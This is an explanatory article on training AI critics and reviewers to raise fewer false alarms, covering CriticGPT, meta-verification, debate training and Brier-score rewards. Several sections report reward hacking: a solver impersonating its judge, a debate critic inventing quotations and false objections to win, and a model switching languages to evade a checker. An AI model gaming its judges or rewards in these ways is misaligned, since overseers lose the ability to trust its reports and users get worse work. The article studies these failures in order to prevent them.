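The argument also assumes that nobody has to read the alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that people bypass a noisy reviewer, so they tuned the one they released to make fewer false claims, even though it would miss more bugs. They warn that a single checker used for both training and human review could fail at both. CriticGPT was meant for a mixture of the two, in which people read its critiques and their ratings influence training. A tired rater might start ignoring true objections, or accept false ones to save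 time, and either mistake would end up in the training data.

Finally, a model may learn to avoid harmless things that the critic rejects. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that interfered with language detection. Both still learned the arithmetic, but a user who wanted a plain answer in English would have been worse off. Trębacz and colleagues expect subtler effects, such as overly cautious or stylized code. Several models in Mahmud's benchmark rejected legal features of SystemVerilog, so a code generator trained on their verdicts could learn to avoid those features even where they were the best way to write the circuit.

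## How can critics be trained not to raise false alarms?

A critic that objects less often raises fewer false alarms but misses more flaws. To reduce false alarms without missing more flaws, developers have to make the critic better at recognizing real ones. They can change what they reward, which examples they train on, or what the critic has to produce. The most promising methods check whether the flaws the critic reports exist. Nearly all the evidence comes from critics working alone or with AI judges, so it doesn't show how much these methods would reduce the amount of correct work that people reject.

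### Choosing how many objections to show

CriticGPT's search picks the critique with the highest total, and developers can adjust how much it objects by changing *m*:

total = reward model's score + *m* × number of passages criticized

Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 and criticizes two passages, while another scores 1.7 and criticizes four. If developers set *m* to 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 2.1. If they set it to 0.2, the longer one wins by 2.5 to 2.4.

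McAleese and colleagues tried four values of *m*, which produced critiques ranging from short and cautious to comprehensive but with more false alarms. Because *m* affects only the output, a team can adjust this balance without retraining the critic, but adjusting *m* doesn't remove the trade-off.

Training can improve the whole tradeoff between comprehensiveness and false claims. Even without the search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims and found more problems than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at the same level of comprehensiveness. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques received high scores from the reward model, they found more real problems and fewer invented ones. A team could therefore show judges only the critiques that score well.

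The right number of objections also depends on how serious the flaws are and how long the reader takes to check each objection. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes if the bug is serious and 12 if it is minor, while a false alarm wastes 5 minutes on top of the time spent checking it. The table applies the formula that Trębacz and colleagues used for OpenAI's code reviewer to show how likely a comment must be to be correct for it to be worth making.

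| | Checking takes 10 minutes | Checking takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 23% | 9% |
| Minor bug | 88% | 35% |

A critic reviewing code should report a possible serious bug even if the bug probably isn't real, but should report a minor one only when it is nearly certain. It can report more of both if it makes them easy to check, for example by supplying a test. This assumes that the critic's probability estimates are roughly right.

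### Giving the critic more information

Most earlier AI code reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, so the improvement did not come simply from reporting fewer problems. Context matters because a function that fails on an empty list is harmless if the rest of the program never gives it one. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

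In a test on problems that people had already confirmed, more computing time also helped, mostly by reducing false alarms. The reviewer found many of the serious problems with little time. Because the test included only known problems, it couldn't show whether any new ones the reviewer reported were real.

In everyday use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But a change doesn't prove that the comment was right. If an author rewrites correct code to satisfy the reviewer, the comment counts as a success, even though the author has made the same mistake as a judge who rejects correct work. Authors often made the change with help from Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer and may share its misunderstanding. Authors may also ignore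 correct comments that aren't worth the effort. The share of correct comments could therefore be higher or lower than 52.7%.

Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer changes that needed a bug fix later. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the code's author believed the comment. But they give no figures, and other improvements in how engineers worked could have contributed.

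### Rewarding accurate verdicts first

In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, critics rewarded only for their effect on another model's answers became too aggressive or too conservative. To fix this, the researchers trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned 1 point for correctly judging whether a math answer was right, whatever the other model did next. In the second, it earned 1 point if the revised answer was right, plus 0.2 if its own verdict on the original answer was right. A penalty also discouraged it from drifting far from what it had learned in the first stage.

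The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on two sets of math problems. "Final" is the share of answers that were right after revision, and "verdict" is the share of original answers that the critic correctly judged as right or wrong.

| Critic | MATH, final | MATH, verdict | AQuA, final | AQuA, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Trained only to imitate example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
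| Two stages, without the verdict reward and drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Full two-stage training | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

On AQuA, the critic that had only imitated examples lowered accuracy, so it must have spoiled right answers more often than it fixed wrong ones. The fully trained critic raised accuracy. The verdict reward and drift penalty in the second stage also seem to matter, because without them the share of AQuA answers the critic judged correctly fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6% after the second.

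*ReCrit* (2026) proposes a reward that explicitly penalizes harmful criticism. A model gets the largest reward when criticism turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the largest penalty when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. It gets a smaller reward when a right answer stays right, and a small penalty when a wrong answer stays wrong.

If those four amounts were +1, −1, +0.3 and −0.1, and criticism was as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, objecting would be worthwhile only when the answer was more than 54% likely to be wrong. For Xi and colleagues' aggressive critic, the equivalent threshold was 17%. The penalty makes the model more cautious, but doesn't by itself help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

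Both methods need training problems with known answers, and neither checks the critic's reasons.

### Checking whether the flaw exists

Meta-verification means checking whether the flaws named in a critique exist and justify its verdict. Shao and colleagues added it to the reward for their critic of mathematical proofs:

reward = format × score × meta-verification

The format reward is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The score reward measures how close the critic's score for the proof is to the experts' score. The meta-verification reward is the rating that another model, the meta-verifier, gives the critique. To train the meta-verifier, Shao and colleagues had experts rate a sample of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, then rewarded the model for giving similar ratings.

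Because the rewards are multiplied, a critique rated 0 gets no reward, however accurate its score for the proof. The table assumes that the meta-verifier detects every invented flaw and rates the critique 0.

| Experts' score for the proof | Critique | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, because it skips a minor case | Gives 0.5 and names the missing case | 1 | 1 |
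| 0.5, because it skips a minor case | Gives 0.5 and invents an algebra mistake | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Gives 0.5 and invents a minor gap | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row is a false alarm about a correct proof. Without the check, it would still have earned half a point.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. The critic apparently gave better reasons, which helps a judge who has to act on them, but this doesn't show that it stopped rejecting correct proofs.

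The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings. Since the critic was trained to earn high scores from the meta-verifier, some of the rise could come from learning which flaws it does not detect. Ratings from experts who had no part in the training would be more convincing.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with an automatic process. The critic analyzed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof received that lowest score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof was labeled correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

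They say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, and that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Repeating the check should remove random mistakes. But if the critic and the meta-verifier are built from similar models, the meta-verifier may accept the critic's false objection, which would then become a training label. Repeating the check may not expose such mistakes, since the models Mahmud tested usually gave the same verdict again.

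In the finished system, the checks seem to have raised few false alarms about the final proofs. The search for a proof could stop early only when one passed 64 separate checks, and human experts agreed that the system had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If each check had wrongly rejected a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 4% of correct proofs would have passed all 64. However, the search selected proofs that the critic rated highly, so it may have discarded correct proofs that the critic rated poorly.

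### Balancing coverage and correctness

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing. Its critic compares two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one.

The researchers had 60,000 pairs of answers with known preferences, but human critiques for only 12,000 of them. They used those critiques to train one model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make, and another to check each point. The checker records whether the critique makes the point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points in these three groups, the quality of the critique is:

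quality = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique that covers three of four points and omits the fourth scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it gets the fourth point wrong instead, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, so omitting a point lowers the score less than getting it wrong. The critic earns this quality reward only when its verdict is right, on top of 1 point for the verdict.

The quality reward made the critic's reasons more like people's. In tests on a version of Gemma 3, GPT-5.5 compared its critiques with human ones. Among right verdicts, 17.1% came with a critique whose main arguments largely disagreed with the human critique, compared with 25.8% when the researchers removed the quality reward. Training on the critic's preferences also raised one model's score on an instruction-following test from 84.8 to 87.1, while training with a critic rewarded only for its verdicts lowered the original score to 83.7.

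However, the formula misses some false alarms because it counts only mistakes about points on the list. If a critique covers all four points and then invents a fifth flaw, its quality is still 1. Fixing this would require checking every claim in the critique as well as every point on the list.

### Objections that a program can check

When another model grades a critique, the critic can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. A fixed rule is much harder to persuade. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained critics to decide whether an image matched its description and, if it didn't, to draw a box around the error. They rewarded the critic according to how well its box matched the correct one:

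overlap score = area inside both boxes / total area that the two boxes cover

Two boxes measuring 10 by 10, one shifted sideways by 5, share an area of 50 and cover a total of 150, so the score is 0.33.

Training with boxes worked as well as training with written explanations, which another model compared with the correct ones. One critic's accuracy on a set of image-checking tasks rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and 67.0% with explanations. Computing the reward took about a thousandth as long with boxes. However, the method needs a correct box for every flawed training image. A box also shows only where the flaw is, so a critic could draw it in the right place and still describe the flaw incorrectly to the judge.

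Zhang and colleagues also raised accuracy slightly, from 67.1% to 68.0% for one critic and from 66.1% to 66.8% for another, by rewarding the verdict and the box on separate training examples. When a single reward covers both, a critic that misjudges the image learns nothing about where the flaw is. Li and colleagues, by contrast, withheld the quality reward after a wrong verdict, because otherwise a critic might learn to earn reward for reasons that sound good. That risk is smaller when a rule grades the reasons.

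When a critic rejects a program and proposes a fix, the fix can be used to check the rejection. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this by running the original program and the fixed one on the same tests, some from the benchmark and some that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original program | Critic's fixed version | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, and behaves the same | Accepts the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
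| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model again, up to twice |

The filter greatly reduced false alarms. The table gives averages for the five models.

| | Correct programs rejected, before | Correct programs rejected, after | Buggy programs accepted, before | Buggy programs accepted, after |
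|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The results are impressive, but the filter used the same benchmark tests that helped define which programs were correct. A team with tests that good could run them directly and would hardly need a critic. With weaker tests, the filter would accept buggy programs more often, as it did on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

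Some false alarms can be caught without tests, because the critic's explanation contradicts its verdict. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that its explanation supported. A filter could send those cases back. It would help less with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which usually made the opposite mistake, accepting a program while describing a defect in it. Jin and Chen also suggest making the critic quote the requirement that the program breaks and give an input that makes the program fail. A person could then check the objection too.

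### Training on accurate critiques

A critic that learns from false critiques tends to write them. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, measured how much harm such examples can do. Trained experts critiqued detailed video captions written by a model, and the model used each critique to correct the caption. The experts revised each critique until the new caption was right, so they had to say what was wrong and how to fix it.

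The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage these critiques in different ways, and they trained a model on each version. For the version with false claims, Gemini replaced correct points with wrong ones, such as saying that a man wore blue when he wore black, and added invented problems to critiques of captions that were already right. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better of two captions, where guessing would score 50%, and how closely their critiques matched the experts' on a standard measure of shared wording.

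| Critiques used for training | Better caption identified | Similarity to experts' critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after a second check | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Experts' critiques before that check | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Suggested fixes removed | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Needed corrections removed | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False claims added | 47.1% | 21.9 |

False claims did the most damage, leaving the model no better than chance at choosing between captions. This doesn't prove that a false alarm is worse than a missed flaw, because replacing a correct point with a wrong one both removes something true and adds something false. Still, the result suggests that training critics on unchecked critiques from other models is risky. Critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after watching the videos gave only 62.0% accuracy.

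Cen and colleagues relied partly on bonuses to keep annotations accurate. Annotators earned a bonus when a reviewer found no errors in their work, and reviewers earned one for each valid correction. Paying reviewers for corrections could encourage them to invent errors, much as rewarding a critic for every objection could encourage false alarms, but annotators could appeal to the project's managers.

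The training data also included captions that were already right, for which the correct critique was that the caption was accurate and needed no edits.

### Training critics by debate

Training by debate gives the critic an opponent that learns to answer its objections. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. One model learned both to solve math problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the share against.

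Training with a critic helped the solver. Without one, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the known answers as the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures.

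The critic's behavior was less encouraging. It was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, whether or not it was. Although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and often did early in training, it rarely did by the end. By then it behaved like a critic instructed to argue against every solution. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

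The judge usually resisted those quibbles. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, falsely claimed the solver had misread the problem and wrote in bold capitals, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, but the solver used similar tactics.

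Even with the stronger judge, when early trials had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also left less room to explain a subtle flaw.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had more mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. They suspect the task was too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict how long it could reason. Carro and colleagues call preventing this kind of exploitation an open challenge.

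Training by debate can therefore produce a better solver without producing a critic that people should trust. A team could use the solver and discard the critic. If it wants to show the critiques to human judges, it needs a reward that penalizes false objections even when the judge believes them.

### Paying the critic when the judge improves

One such reward would pay the critic for making the judge's beliefs more accurate. The Brier score, the squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, provides a way to measure this:

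reward = (*p* before − *o*)² − (*p* after − *o*)²

Here *p* is the judge's probability that the work is flawed, and *o* is 1 if it is flawed and 0 if it is correct. Suppose an objection raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.6. If the work is correct, the critic's reward is 0.3² − 0.6², or −0.27. If the work is flawed, the reward is 0.7² − 0.4², or +0.33. If the critic stays silent and the judge's belief doesn't change, the reward is 0.

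A critic that is uncertain whether the work is flawed has to weigh both possibilities. The table shows its expected reward if it puts the chance of a flaw at 50%.

| Judge's probability of a flaw after the critique | Reward if the work is correct | Reward if the work is flawed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.16 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| 60% | −0.27 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
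| 90% | −0.72 | +0.48 | −0.12 |

Under the Brier reward, the critic earns most, on average, by bringing the judge to its own level of confidence, so exaggerating lowers its average reward. If the reward were based on the judge's verdict, a critic that was 60% sure of a flaw would do best by making the judge certain of one. The Brier reward also gives the critic a reason to reassure the judge about good work. A critic that lowers the judge's probability of a flaw in correct work from 30% to 10% earns 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08.

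Nobody appears to have trained a critic this way. The closest test is another experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who rewarded a critic for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting a solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly. A version rewarded for judging the solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well, so the difficulty seems to have been learning to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

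Their reward didn't subtract the judge's accuracy before it saw the critique, but this matters little, because subtracting it changes the size of each critique's reward and not which critique of a given piece of work gets the highest one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts would be a bigger change. It might also give the critic a clearer signal, since a critique could be rewarded for moving the judge partway toward the correct verdict.

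To compute the reward, developers would need work whose quality they already know, including plenty of correct work. They could use programs with thorough tests, or insert bugs into good programs and include the originals. Because training takes far more critiques than people could read, they would also need an AI that accurately predicts how a critique would change a person's belief. If that AI were easier to fool than people, the critic would learn tricks that don't work on people. If it were harder to fool, the critic would fool it too rarely for training to reveal which false objections people believe. Developers would have to keep comparing the AI's predictions with the responses of real judges, ideally ones with the same expertise as the critic's eventual readers.

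Even with a perfect model of the judge, training could still reward the critic for using false claims to persuade the judge of the right verdict. If a program is flawed, an invented bug that raises the judge's suspicion from 30% to 60% gets the same reward, 0.33, as a real bug that raises it by the same amount. The critic could learn to work out whether the program was flawed and then say whatever was most convincing.

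Shao and colleagues' meta-verification could close this gap, but multiplying the two rewards would create another. A false objection to correct work earns −0.27, and multiplying that by a quality rating of 0 would cancel the penalty. Developers should instead multiply only the gains by the quality rating. An invented bug would then earn 0 when the work was flawed and −0.27 when it was correct.
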